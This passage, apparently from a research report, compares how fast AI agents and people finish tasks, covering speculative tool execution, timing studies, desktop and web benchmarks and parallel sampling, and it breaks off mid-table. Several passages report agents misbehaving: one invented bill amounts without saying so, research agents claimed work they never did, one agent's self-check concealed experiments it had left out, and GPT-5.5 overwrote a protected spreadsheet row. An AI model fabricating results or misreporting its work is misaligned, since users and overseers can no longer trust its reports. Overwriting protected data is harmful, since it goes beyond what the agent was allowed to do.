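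| Coding (Choi and colleagues) | 39% | 2.6 |
| Coding, with start-up (Zheng and colleagues) | 55–60% | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Running scientific models (Wiedmann and colleagues) | 54–73% | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| Machine-learning research (Chang and colleagues) | about 90% | 1.1 |

Measurements on the scientific tasks match the low end of this table. The smallest Qwen model generated text 1.8 times as fast as the largest (127 vs. 70 tokens per second) but took only 1.2 times as many steps per minute (7.2 vs. 6.1). It also used more steps in each run.

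A faster model can increase tool time, which the law assumes stays unchanged. Choi and colleagues found that when many agents share a machine, faster model replies cause more of their tools to run at once and compete for the processor. A faster model can then bring almost no gain.

### How to shorten tool time

The simplest way to reduce waiting is to make several tool calls in one step so that they run at the same time, which works only if no call needs the result of another. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 15 to 25% of tool calls could run alongside the call before them, on GAIA and on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. For example, an agent usually has to see the search results before it can choose a page to open. The gain is therefore small. If tools take 37% of the time, the highest share measured in *SPORK*, all calls take equally long, and a quarter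 of them overlap completely with the one before, the run becomes about 1.1 times as fast. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded made only 1.2 tool calls per step on average.

A harness can also start a tool before the model has finished asking for it. SPORK, the system that Bai and colleagues built, does this by making the model guess its own next call:

1. As soon as the model has written the first token of its reasoning, SPORK starts a second stream of text from the same cached context and forces it to write a tool call immediately.
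2. If the probabilities of the tokens in that call are high enough, SPORK runs the tool while the first stream is still reasoning.
3. When the first stream reaches its own tool call, SPORK compares the two. If they match exactly, the model gets the result at once or after a shorter wait. If not, the harness runs the correct call as usual.

The model often settles on a tool early but decides the details late. On GAIA, the first guess named the right tool 98% of the time but had all the inputs right only 8% of the time. After 80% of the reasoning, the inputs were right 61% of the time, and at the end 97.5%. Waiting therefore makes the guess better but leaves less reasoning time in which to run the tool. The method saves time when

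**share of steps with a correct guess × time saved on each of them > extra time per step spent on guessing**

For an agent that spends 37% of its time on tools, perfect guessing would make a run at most 1.58 times as fast. With real web searches on GAIA, SPORK cut the median time per question by 10%, from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. It cut the 95th-percentile time, which only the slowest 5% of questions exceed, by 18%.

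Starting a tool call early can save no more time than the model spends writing before the call. Starting a ten-minute test run seven seconds early, for example, saves seven seconds. The saving is therefore small relative to the few long calls that take up most of the tool time. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, calls of more than a minute were 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time, while the median model call took only a few seconds.

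Other systems therefore look several steps ahead. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), a small, fast model carries out a chain of steps in a separate copy of the environment. If the main model's next call matches the first step of the chain, the agent accepts the remaining steps and their results. This cut the time by 19% on simulated telecom customer service and by 45% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks on AppWorld, perhaps because the smaller model had chosen some of the steps.

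*TomasuLLM* describes a system that runs tool calls out of order but shows the model a result only after checking every earlier step. It made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three sets of coding tasks. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that also guesses what a tool will return. It chooses its guesses by how much time each is likely to save, since guessing many quick calls correctly saves little. It shortened command-line tasks by 12 to 33%, and the gain grew as text generation got faster. All these systems need a way to undo a wrong guess, because a command can delete a file or change a database.

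Running tools early saves almost no time when they are already fast. *ETA* (2026) reports that tools took only 4.1% of the time for a Qwen3 model on simulated customer service, so starting them early could make the work at most 1.043 times as fast. On steps where the guess at the tool call was right, the model spent 39% of the time reasoning after the result had arrived. The paper's method cuts that reasoning short. Removing all of it would make those steps 1.6 times as fast, but would give the model less time to revise its decision.

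Storing results avoids some calls. In the deployed search service that Chang and colleagues studied, repeated queries made up 67% of all search calls, and reusing stored results saved 19% of the total search time.

### Waiting for people

Almost all of these measurements come from runs without a person, but in practice an agent may stop to ask permission for a command, clarify an instruction or get its next task. In the deployed coding service, the model or a tool was running for only 20% of the median session, so making the model and all the tools instant would have made that session at most 1.25 times as fast. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. Pauses are not the same as human effort, since the user may be doing other work and some pauses are waits for a helper agent.

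Pauses longer than five minutes also slowed the next step, because the service no longer had the session's context cached and the model had to process the whole context again. This happened at least once in 59% of sessions.

Waiting for a person to answer a single question can take longer than the time an agent saves. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes for a task. With an agent, the developer spends 5 minutes writing instructions, the agent works for 10, and checking the result takes 20. The task takes 35 minutes, so the speed ratio is 1.7. Counting only the agent's running time would give a ratio of 6. If the agent also has to wait an hour for permission because the developer is away, the task takes 95 minutes and the ratio drops to 0.6.

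Checking an AI's work can take much longer than the work itself. OpenAI's GDPval comparison allowed 109 minutes for an expert's review, about 24 times as long as GPT-5 took to do the average task.

METR has tested the combined effect of prompting, waiting and checking in two randomised trials. In the first, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own repositories, with AI tools allowed on only some tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's summary, quoted in Willison (2025). This is a speed ratio of 0.84. The tools could write code much faster than a person can type, so the developers must have lost more time on other parts of the work than they saved on writing. They also knew their repositories well, which makes the human baseline hard to beat.

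METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, a speed ratio of 1.2 (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more). New recruits finished in 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a small slowdown.

METR (2026) believes these results probably understate the benefit. Between 30 and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and AI would probably have helped most with those tasks. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it regards the data as very weak evidence of how much, and it is changing the design of the study. The second trial also ended before the agents available in late 2026 were released, and those agents can work for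 longer without help.

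## Software, data and office tasks: measured times

Other studies time an agent and a person separately on the same task, whereas METR's two trials timed people who worked with AI tools. When agents succeed at work that consists of files, code and text, they usually finish sooner than people, and several estimates put them at about six to ten times as fast. The ratio depends heavily on which runs a study counts and which people it times.

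### Agents and people on the same tasks

METR attributes agents' speed on the tasks they complete mainly to their taking fewer actions than people. An agent often writes a program in one go, where a person writes it piece by piece, and it has to look up less. Many agents also write code much faster than people do. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

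The harness can greatly affect how long an agent takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 on the same 34 tasks, with the same instructions, in its usual harness, Claude Code, and in Codex. The runs in Codex took a median of 1.7 times as long. On exam questions, the model wrote about 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex at the same generation speed, and answered 43 of 54 correctly, compared with 48 in Claude Code. The Codex runs also went through a reseller, which may explain part of the difference. A comparison of Fable 5.1's speed with a person's could therefore be off by a factor of 1.7 because of the agent's setup.

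Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, timed people and AI agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as predicting stock prices, checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. For each task they hired three freelancers through Upwork, all with relevant training and current professional experience, who could use any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus (a commercial agent) and OpenHands, an open-source harness, which ran once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4. Programs checked each result at several points.

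Over all tasks, agents needed 88.6% less time than people. An agent that gives up early would look fast, so Wang and colleagues also compared only the tasks that both sides completed. There the agents took 88.3% less time, which is a speed ratio of about 8.5. The two figures are nearly equal, so early stopping explains little of the gap. (The paper's introduction describes agents as up to 96.6% faster, but that figure is the reduction in actions.)

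These results fit METR's explanation. On the tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than humans because they took 96.4% fewer actions, even though each agent action took about three times as long as a human one. Part of the difference in the number of actions comes from how the study counts them. One agent action can write an entire file, while one human action may be typing a short phrase.

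The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the agents' failures looked like finished work. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Even when both met the requirements, the freelancers sometimes did more. Two of the three freelancers who built the web page made it work on laptops, phones and tablets, while every agent made a version for laptops only. Some of the human time therefore went into quality that the speed ratio does not measure.

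About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools, so the human baseline is partly AI-assisted. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, and those who handed it the whole task worked 17.7% slower. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to checking and correcting the AI's work, and to the lower expertise of people who delegated everything.

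The study also tested dividing the work between a person and an agent. Manus had failed some data-analysis tasks because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis, and the job took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. That speed ratio of about 3.2 is well below 8.5, but the agent could not have finished this work by itself.

### Office work

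GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional office work, gave much higher ratios, such as 90 for GPT-5, before counting time for review and rework. The ratios also leave out the time people often spend at work finding out what is wanted, because Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context in each prompt. The models did worse in an experiment that gave them less context. The test excludes tasks that need private software, unwritten knowledge, or communication with other people. On such tasks, agents would probably spend more of their time waiting. Patwardhan and colleagues claim only that models could save time when experts oversee them.

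Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, reran the 220 public GDPval tasks with newer, openly available models and compared the results with those of experts working alone and experts using AI. The strongest model, GLM 5.2, worked as an agent in OpenHands. On tasks where its result was at least as good as an AI-assisted expert's, it took about 84% less time than the expert, making it about six times as fast. The assisted experts took about 23% less time than the unassisted ones. If that difference also held on the tasks GLM 5.2 did well, the model would be about eight times as fast as unassisted experts, close to the figure from the freelancers.

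Several differences could explain why this ratio is so far below GPT-5's 90. GLM 5.2 ran as an agent on servers that handled 20 tasks at once, its times were compared with those of experts who had AI, and only its good results counted. Adding hardware would probably not have closed the gap. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, eight graphics chips cut completion time by only 22% compared with one.

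GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of assisted experts about half as often as that of experts working alone. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the work and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so some runs counted as successes were probably failures, and some counted as failures were probably successes.

Zeinali and colleagues calculate that GLM 5.2 saves an average of 1.64 expert hours per task. They count a successful run as saving the expert's time minus the agent's, and a failed run as saving no time. This leaves out any time a person loses waiting for a failed run and the time needed to find out which results are good.

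Companies that use agents report similar advantages. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems. Interviewed teams said that agents that take minutes were still ten times faster than people at the same work, such as preparing requests for insurance approval and sorting through software failures. In the survey, 66% allowed response times of minutes or longer.

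These are developers' reports, and the sample covers only agents already in use, so it leaves out failed projects. The human times may also include time spent waiting. According to Pan and colleagues, speed mattered most where staff were short and the task was secondary to their main job. If a request waits an hour before a clinician spends ten minutes on it, it takes 70 minutes of wall-clock time. An agent that answers in seven minutes is only 1.4 times faster in working time but ten times faster in wall-clock time, which is the relevant measure for the patient.

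### How long current agents run

The best measurements of recent agents' running times come from Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 existing tests. The tasks include science questions, programming, web research, editing presentations, using a desktop computer and reproducing research. The agents worked at maximum reasoning effort in their usual harnesses. In one experiment they had no time limit and stopped when they considered the task finished. Before that, in a separate session, each agent forecast how long the task would take. In another experiment, the agents had to work for a set period:

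| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median running time, no limit | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Increase in running time when asked to work 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 12.1 times | 5.0 times |
| Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest request | 62% | 64% | 63% |

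A person would have to finish a typical task in about 6 to 13 minutes to beat these agents. The suite contains many tasks that would take a person much longer, such as rewriting a program from scratch, but also 52 exam questions, some of which a specialist might answer quickly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not time people, so their data cannot give a speed ratio.

In a preliminary study, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated how long tasks would take themselves, a leading AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but both estimated that they would be about ten times faster on long ones. For rewriting LuaJIT, which runs programs written in Lua, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself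 and 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, for a person.

Such forecasts are weak evidence of how long people take, since the models misjudge even their own times. In the main experiment, Sol overestimated its running time about threefold. If its estimates of human times were accurate, it would actually be about nine times faster than people, but if it overestimated those times by the same factor, it would still be three times faster. Telling which is right would require measured human times.

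### What extra time buys

The time an agent takes also depends on how long the user asks it to work. On most of the exam questions that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used to compare harnesses, GPT-6 Astra took about 1.4 minutes when asked to work for 75 seconds and about 20 minutes when asked to work for 20 minutes. A person's time would be the same in both cases, so the speed ratio would differ by a factor of about 14.

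RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering that METR introduced in 2024, compared agents and human experts under different time budgets. Agents scored higher on short budgets, but the experts improved more with extra time and scored higher on long ones. A single speed ratio can't describe this pattern, because an agent might reach a modest score several times faster than a person and never reach a high one.

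Agents can now complete much longer tasks. By May 2026, METR warned that its test suite, which includes RE-Bench problems, could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The crossover that RE-Bench found therefore no longer describes current agents. It is less clear whether people still gain more from extra time than agents do, because the recent studies of long runs timed only agents.

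Agents given more time often do no better. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the longest request on each task with the shortest. With the longest request, Astra ran about 12 times longer, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks, stayed the same on 64% and fell on about 13%. Fable 5.1 and Sol improved on about as many tasks as Astra, although their running times grew far less.

This result should be read with caution. Some tasks left little room to improve, since Astra answered 96% of the graduate-level science questions correctly across all requested times. Each agent also ran each task only once per requested time, so some of the gains and losses are chance. The transcripts suggest another explanation, that Astra did not always use the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 of its agentic runs that ended on time. Astra was still improving its result or waiting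 for a necessary job in 11 of them, was rechecking earlier work in 24, and went to sleep in 14.

Extra time helps on some tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 36% on one desktop task when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. In a preliminary study of program rewriting, Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and passed 96.8% of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes and passed 82%. The models differ in more than running time, so the comparison does not show that Sol would have caught up with another hour. But an agent has more use for an extra hour when rewriting a program than when answering a multiple-choice question.

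When nobody sets how long an agent works, longer runs often have worse results. *BIABench* tested six agents on 16 analyses of microscope images, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria, that biologists had already published. All six used GPT-5.6 Sol and did each task three times. The runs with the worst results took about twice as long as the good ones, and this held for every agent.

Much of this gap arises because hard analyses take longer and fail more often. Claude Code took a median of 82 minutes on a three-dimensional task where none of the six agents averaged above 0.05, and 4 minutes on a routine one. Ranking the runs by length within each task removes this effect, and the average scores of the shortest and longest thirds then differ by only 0.03. In 70 cases where an agent's three runs on the same task had clearly different scores, the longest run scored best in 20, slightly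 fewer than expected by chance. A long run therefore indicates a hard task, but is almost no help in judging whether that attempt succeeded.

The slower setups did not score higher. Agentic-J, an agent built for biology, took 32 minutes per task and scored 0.55, while Claude Code took 11 minutes and scored 0.65. Running Claude Code with Opus 5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol raised the time from 11 to 27.5 minutes, while the score went from 0.65 to 0.63. BIABench has no human times. It assumes that experts could score almost perfectly, since the correct answers come from published work, but nobody recorded how long that work took.

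Some of the longest runs produced the weakest results. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 unsolved research problems, most of them from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. For each problem, an agent received a published paper with its code and data, and had to carry out a follow-up that one of the paper's scientists had proposed. The agents had no time limit, and a program restarted each one up to five times so that it could review and improve its submission. They worked for 1,943 hours, an average of about 14 hours per submission.

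None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed a check for honesty. Ninety described methods that did not match their code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. The longest-running agents were among the weakest:

| Agent | Median running time | Honesty conditions met | Research conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 hours | 65% | 52% |
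| GLM-5.3 | 13.9 hours | 54% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9 hours | 89% | 75% |

Most of this pattern reflects differences between the agents. When Lee and colleagues compared agents on the same problem, the one that ran longer met fewer of the research conditions in roughly two thirds of pairs. When they compared an agent's own runs across problems, running time had almost no relation to the result, so there is no sign that running longer hurt or helped an agent.

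A close reading of 64 submissions suggests why. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own work too easily. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of its schedule. It then checked its progress against that schedule, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete. Restarting an agent does little good if it repeats the same faulty check. Nobody has completed these follow-ups, so there is no successful AI run or human time from which to calculate a speed ratio.

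### How selection changes the ratio

Most of the favourable ratios above count only tasks that the agent completed. A user who hands over a task does not know in advance whether it will be one of them. Suppose that the agent is *s* times faster than a person when it succeeds, that it succeeds with probability *p*, and that the person does the task alone after a failure. If successful and failed runs take equally long and the person recognises a failure at once, the expected speed ratio is

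**1 / (1/*s* + 1 − *p*)**

| Success rate | *s* = 8.5 (freelancer study) | *s* = 90 (GPT-5 on GDPval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.5 | 90 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

However fast the agent is, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), so an agent that succeeds half the time can at most halve the expected time. Once an agent is fast enough, making it more reliable therefore saves more time than making it faster. For the agents in the freelancer study, raising the success rate from 80% to 90% would save about as much time as keeping it at 80% and making them ten times faster.

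Real conditions are often worse than the formula assumes. If failed runs take about twice as long as good ones, as in *BIABench*, the ratio at 50% in the first column drops from 1.6 to 1.5. Reviewing the result also takes time. In *BIABench*, neither the running time nor the apparent quality of the method showed which runs had succeeded, so a user might have to redo part of the analysis to check the result.

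Retrying a failed task with the agent would take less time than doing it by hand, but only if failures are random. According to METR, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the mixed third. Agents are also likely to be quick on the tasks where they always succeed, so a time ratio from successful runs mostly describes the work that suits agents best.

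The choice of people to compare against matters as much. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and METR says they probably overstate how long an expert would need in their own job. It suggests reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that gap applied to an agent that is 8.5 times faster than a newcomer, the agent would work at about 0.5 to 1.7 times a maintainer's speed.

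That calculation corrects the human's time for unfamiliarity with the project, but not the agent's. METR's agents also start without context, and an agent with good notes on a project might need fewer steps. Much everyday work is done by people who don't know the code or the subject well, and for them the newcomer's time is the right baseline. The ratio for a project's maintainer matters most when a company considers replacing its experts or speeding up its leading researchers.

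Top experts would be faster still, but none of these studies timed them. As an illustration, if a company's top coder, the standard in the AI 2027 forecast, were three times as fast as the freelancers, a ratio of 8.5 would shrink to 2.8.

The freelancer comparison is also dated, because its agents used models from 2024 and 2025. Success rates have probably risen a great deal since then, which would raise the ratio in the table above even if the agents were no faster. The change in running time is harder to predict, because newer models may need fewer steps but can also spend longer on each task, as the reasoning models in GDPval did.

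## Tasks on screens and in real time, where agents are often slower

The agents in the previous section worked mostly through code and files. Many everyday tasks instead require a graphical interface. Computer-use agents operate these interfaces as people do, with a mouse and keyboard, but they have often taken longer than people, and in one test more than twenty times as long.

### Why operating a screen is slow for a model

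At each step, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model interprets it, reasons about what to do and writes an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. The harness carries out the action, which may only open a menu, then waits for the screen to change and takes another screenshot.

People can look and act at the same time. Someone filling in a form looks at the next field while typing in the current one, and someone dragging a slider watches it move and stops at the right value. A model that receives only still pictures has to choose the end point of the drag in advance, let go, check a new screenshot and try again if it misses. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mini had to drag a meter to 42%. The meter was only about 100 pixels wide, so the agent kept missing, and it had reached about 28% when its 20 steps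 ran out. People averaged fewer than two actions on tasks with such meters.

### The first measurements and later models

OSWorld, the desktop test from the first section, has 369 tasks, such as editing a document or changing a browser setting. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) reported in *OSWorld-Human*, first posted in June 2025, that an agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs. They estimated that a person with basic computer skills would need under 30 seconds, which gives a speed ratio of at most 0.04.

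They also timed each stage of two leading agents of the time on 39 of the tasks. Agent S2 spent 53% of its time planning and 34% checking whether its last action had worked. GTA1 spent 75% planning and 23% choosing between candidate plans. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's.

Steps got slower as a run went on because each prompt contained the screenshots and notes from all the earlier steps. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones. Misplaced clicks also wasted time. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the agent had the right plan but repeatedly clicked in the wrong place. It spent 18 steps and 27 minutes on one such mistake while trying to change a browser's search engine.

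Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand a short sequence of actions for every task and concluded that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The higher figure applies when several actions are allowed per screenshot. Both figures are the best agent's success rate divided by an efficiency score that also penalises long failures, so they probably overstate the extra steps on tasks the agent completed.

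These agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, and the best one in the comparison completed 41.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder successor. Later models also generate little text on the original tasks. At 50 tokens a second, the Opus and Astra agents in *cua-speedrun* would spend at most about 36 seconds per task generating text, while people take a median of roughly two minutes to complete a task. Current agents may therefore match or beat people on many short desktop tasks, although the 36 seconds excludes the time needed to process screenshots and wait for programs to respond.

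### Everyday websites and single controls

Websites have been harder for agents. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as buying a product, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Its software blocked the final request, so no agent placed an order. Human annotators completed every task under the same recording setup, in a median of 266 seconds. The agents had up to 30 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed the most tasks, took a median of 593 seconds.

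| Model | Tasks passed | Median time, all runs | Time, successful runs | Speed ratio, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 593 s | 698 s | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 621 s | 669 s | 0.40 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 1,734 s | 1,089 s | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 196 s | 437 s | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 456 s | 313 s | 0.85 |

Each ratio is the human median time for all 153 tasks divided by the agent's time on the tasks it passed. If those tasks were easier than average, the ratios overstate the agents' speed relative to people. GPT-5.4 looks faster than people across all its runs only because it usually gave up, after a median of four tool calls.

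Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser calls in its successful runs, or about one every 11 seconds. Some obstacles were unrelated to the model's speed. Of 26 failed Sonnet runs that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, eight ran into a check meant to block bots, and seven stopped just before the final submission. Newer models have since replaced all five in the table, so current agents may do better.

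ComponentBench tests the smallest pieces of such work. Each of its 2,910 tasks is built around one control, such as a slider, a menu or a date picker, and a person took 4.8 seconds on average. Guan and colleagues compared times only on tasks that the agent solved. The fastest setup, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks on the controls in its screenshots, took 14.2 seconds, 3.7 times as long as the person. The slowest, GPT-5 mini with unmarked screenshots, took 71.8 seconds, 21.5 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 ran only on a separate set of 912 harder tasks and took 9.5 times as long as the person.

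The fastest setup was slow because each step took a long time. In about 86% of the tasks it solved, it used no more steps than the person did. For the slowest setup the share was 39%, so extra steps also slowed it down. Exactly how many times slower the agents were is uncertain, since an agent's average time could shift by up to 11 seconds when Guan and colleagues repeated a set of runs. The human baseline is also hard to match, because the person did each task twice and kept the shorter attempt.

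### Workflows that take people hours

*OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 longer tasks that take skilled people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts in an email inbox, bank records and an earlier report, while new messages change the requirements. The paper reports how many steps and tokens the agents used, but not how long they took.

A rough estimate is possible from its figures. The harness paused for three seconds after each action, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made an average of 482 and 150 tool calls per task. Assuming that every call counts as an action and that both models write 60 tokens a second:

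| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Tokens written per task | 224,000 | 37,100 |
| Writing time | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Pauses | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Estimated total | 86 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Speed ratio against the human median of 96 minutes | 1.1 | 5.4 |

Processing the screenshots would add to both totals, so the true ratios are probably lower. The gap between the models comes partly from how they work. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to other programs, while Claude Opus 4.7, the only Opus model in that analysis, spent about 37% on these and about the same share on the graphical interface.

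Neither agent would save a user time on average. The previous section's formula, which assumes a person redoes every failed task, gives an expected speed ratio of 0.59 with Opus 4.8 and 0.95 with GPT-5.5. Users would do somewhat better if they gave the agents only short tasks, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes.

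However, of the tasks that take people under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. On a travel-booking site, for example, a promotional pop-up kept moving around the screen. The agent could see the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

### Screens that do not wait

On most of the tasks above, a slow agent only finishes late, but it can fail when the screen keeps changing. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) published 50 tasks of this kind in *Realtime-Bench*, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. In one, the agent has to win an auction before bidding closes, and in another it steers a moving snake to eat five apples. They tested 12 models, which received one screenshot a second and a list of the controls it showed. They also recruited 27 people through Prolific, a service for finding study participants, and had five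 of them attempt each task.

| | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success in games | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| Success on web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% |
| Average time between actions in games | 0.87 s | 2.9 to 11.1 s (all agents) |

People beat agents at games because they acted several times as often. When an obstacle crosses the screen in two seconds, a person has time to act twice, but an agent can't act at all. The agents also missed anything that happened between screenshots.

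Tang and colleagues attribute the agents' lead on the web tasks to their knowledge and their ability to work through detailed instructions quickly. The human participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, so slower reading alone does not explain why they lost. They first saw the page when the clock started, and had to apply unfamiliar rules to it under time pressure. People who use such sites every day would probably have done much better than 7.3%.

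To test the models' decisions separately from their speed, Tang and colleagues also ran the tasks with the clock stopped while the model was thinking. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high reasoning effort, then both succeeded on 70% of tasks, compared with 14% and 24% in real time. When the clock instead advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model wrote, however long its provider took, they succeeded on 30% and 34%. Much of the loss therefore comes from how much the models write, and better servers alone would not remove it.

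More reasoning helped when the clock was stopped but often hurt in real time. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42% at low effort to 58% at high effort with the clock stopped, but fell from 16% to 8% in real time. In a game of Gomoku with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates for its first move and ran out of time. Faster models did not always do better. OpenAI Decisions, a model that picks from a list of options, took 1.1 seconds per decision and succeeded on about 9% of tasks, while GPT-6 Astra took three to four seconds and succeeded on about 42%.

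An agent can also avoid some of these failures without getting faster. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had a 27-billion-weight model click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds it always missed, because it aimed at the balloon's position in the screenshot it had reasoned about. When the software used the latest screenshot to correct the coordinates just before the click, success rose from 0 to 100% and the response took exactly as long as before. The correction works when only the target moves, but if the right action changes, the model has to decide again.

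### Whether the slowness will last

Computer-use agents spend so little time on tools that faster generation should help them more than most of the agents discussed earlier. If time on the 12-minute formatting task was split the way Agent S2's is on average, screenshots and actions took about 24 seconds. With an instant model, the agent would take about as long as the person, even with its unnecessary steps.

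Games are harder to speed up. A model that generates 64 tokens a second and must act every 0.87 seconds could write at most about 55 tokens per action, including its reasoning. At 360 tokens a second, the top speed of GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, it could write about 310. Both figures assume that the first token appears instantly, but it took about three seconds in the coding sessions described earlier. Agents for such tasks need a short wait before the first token as much as fast generation.

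Agents can also save time by taking several actions per screenshot. Abhyankar and colleagues found that spreadsheet tasks took 13.2 actions on average but only 4.5 looks at the screen, since a person can click a cell, type a formula and press Enter without checking in between. In *OSWorld 2.0*, letting Claude Opus 4.8 group its actions this way cut its average number of turns from 190 to 103 and slightly raised its success rate. It still wrote 86% as many tokens, so most of its writing time remained.

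Agents can use scripts instead of clicks. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same 440 desktop tasks through either the screen or typed commands. The best screen agent completed 59.1% and the best command-line agent 48.2%. Giving the command-line agent more commands raised its score to 69.3%, which suggests that it had lacked commands it needed. The researchers used the test's own checks to decide which commands to add, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

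Better interfaces shorten the work further. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, ran the same agent on old and new versions of desktop programs, which it controlled through code. The agent failed to draw a map of countries' GDP after 33 turns with a 2019-era version of the mapping program QGIS. It succeeded in 11 turns with a newer version, which has a single command for dividing the data into equal intervals. Wu and colleagues then built a system that generates such commands for existing programs. Its basic commands cut token use by about 73% across eight programs and raised the success rate by about four percentage points. They did not time the agents, but fewer tokens and turns should mean shorter runs.

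These shortcuts carry risks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their *OSWorld 2.0* runs, and in one task GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. The shortcuts also depend on the software's owner, who can offer commands to attract agents as customers or block automated visitors, which can keep agents slow or shut them out even if the models get faster.

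## Parallel sampling: spending compute to save time

The expected speed ratios in the last two sections assume that a person redoes every task the agent fails. An operator can instead run the agent again, either one attempt after another or through parallel sampling, which means running several independent attempts at the same task at once and then choosing or combining the results. Parallel sampling uses extra compute to shorten the wait, but it saves less time than a simple calculation suggests, because attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same tasks.

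### Retries in series and attempts at once

Suppose that each attempt takes time *T* and succeeds with probability *p*, and that someone can tell at once whether it has succeeded. An operator who retries until an attempt works needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

**expected time to a success = *T* / *p***

If the operator starts *N* attempts at once, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so

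**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

The wait is about *T*, and the attempts use *N* times the compute of a single one.

| Success rate of one attempt | 4 at once | 8 at once | 16 at once | Average number of attempts in series |
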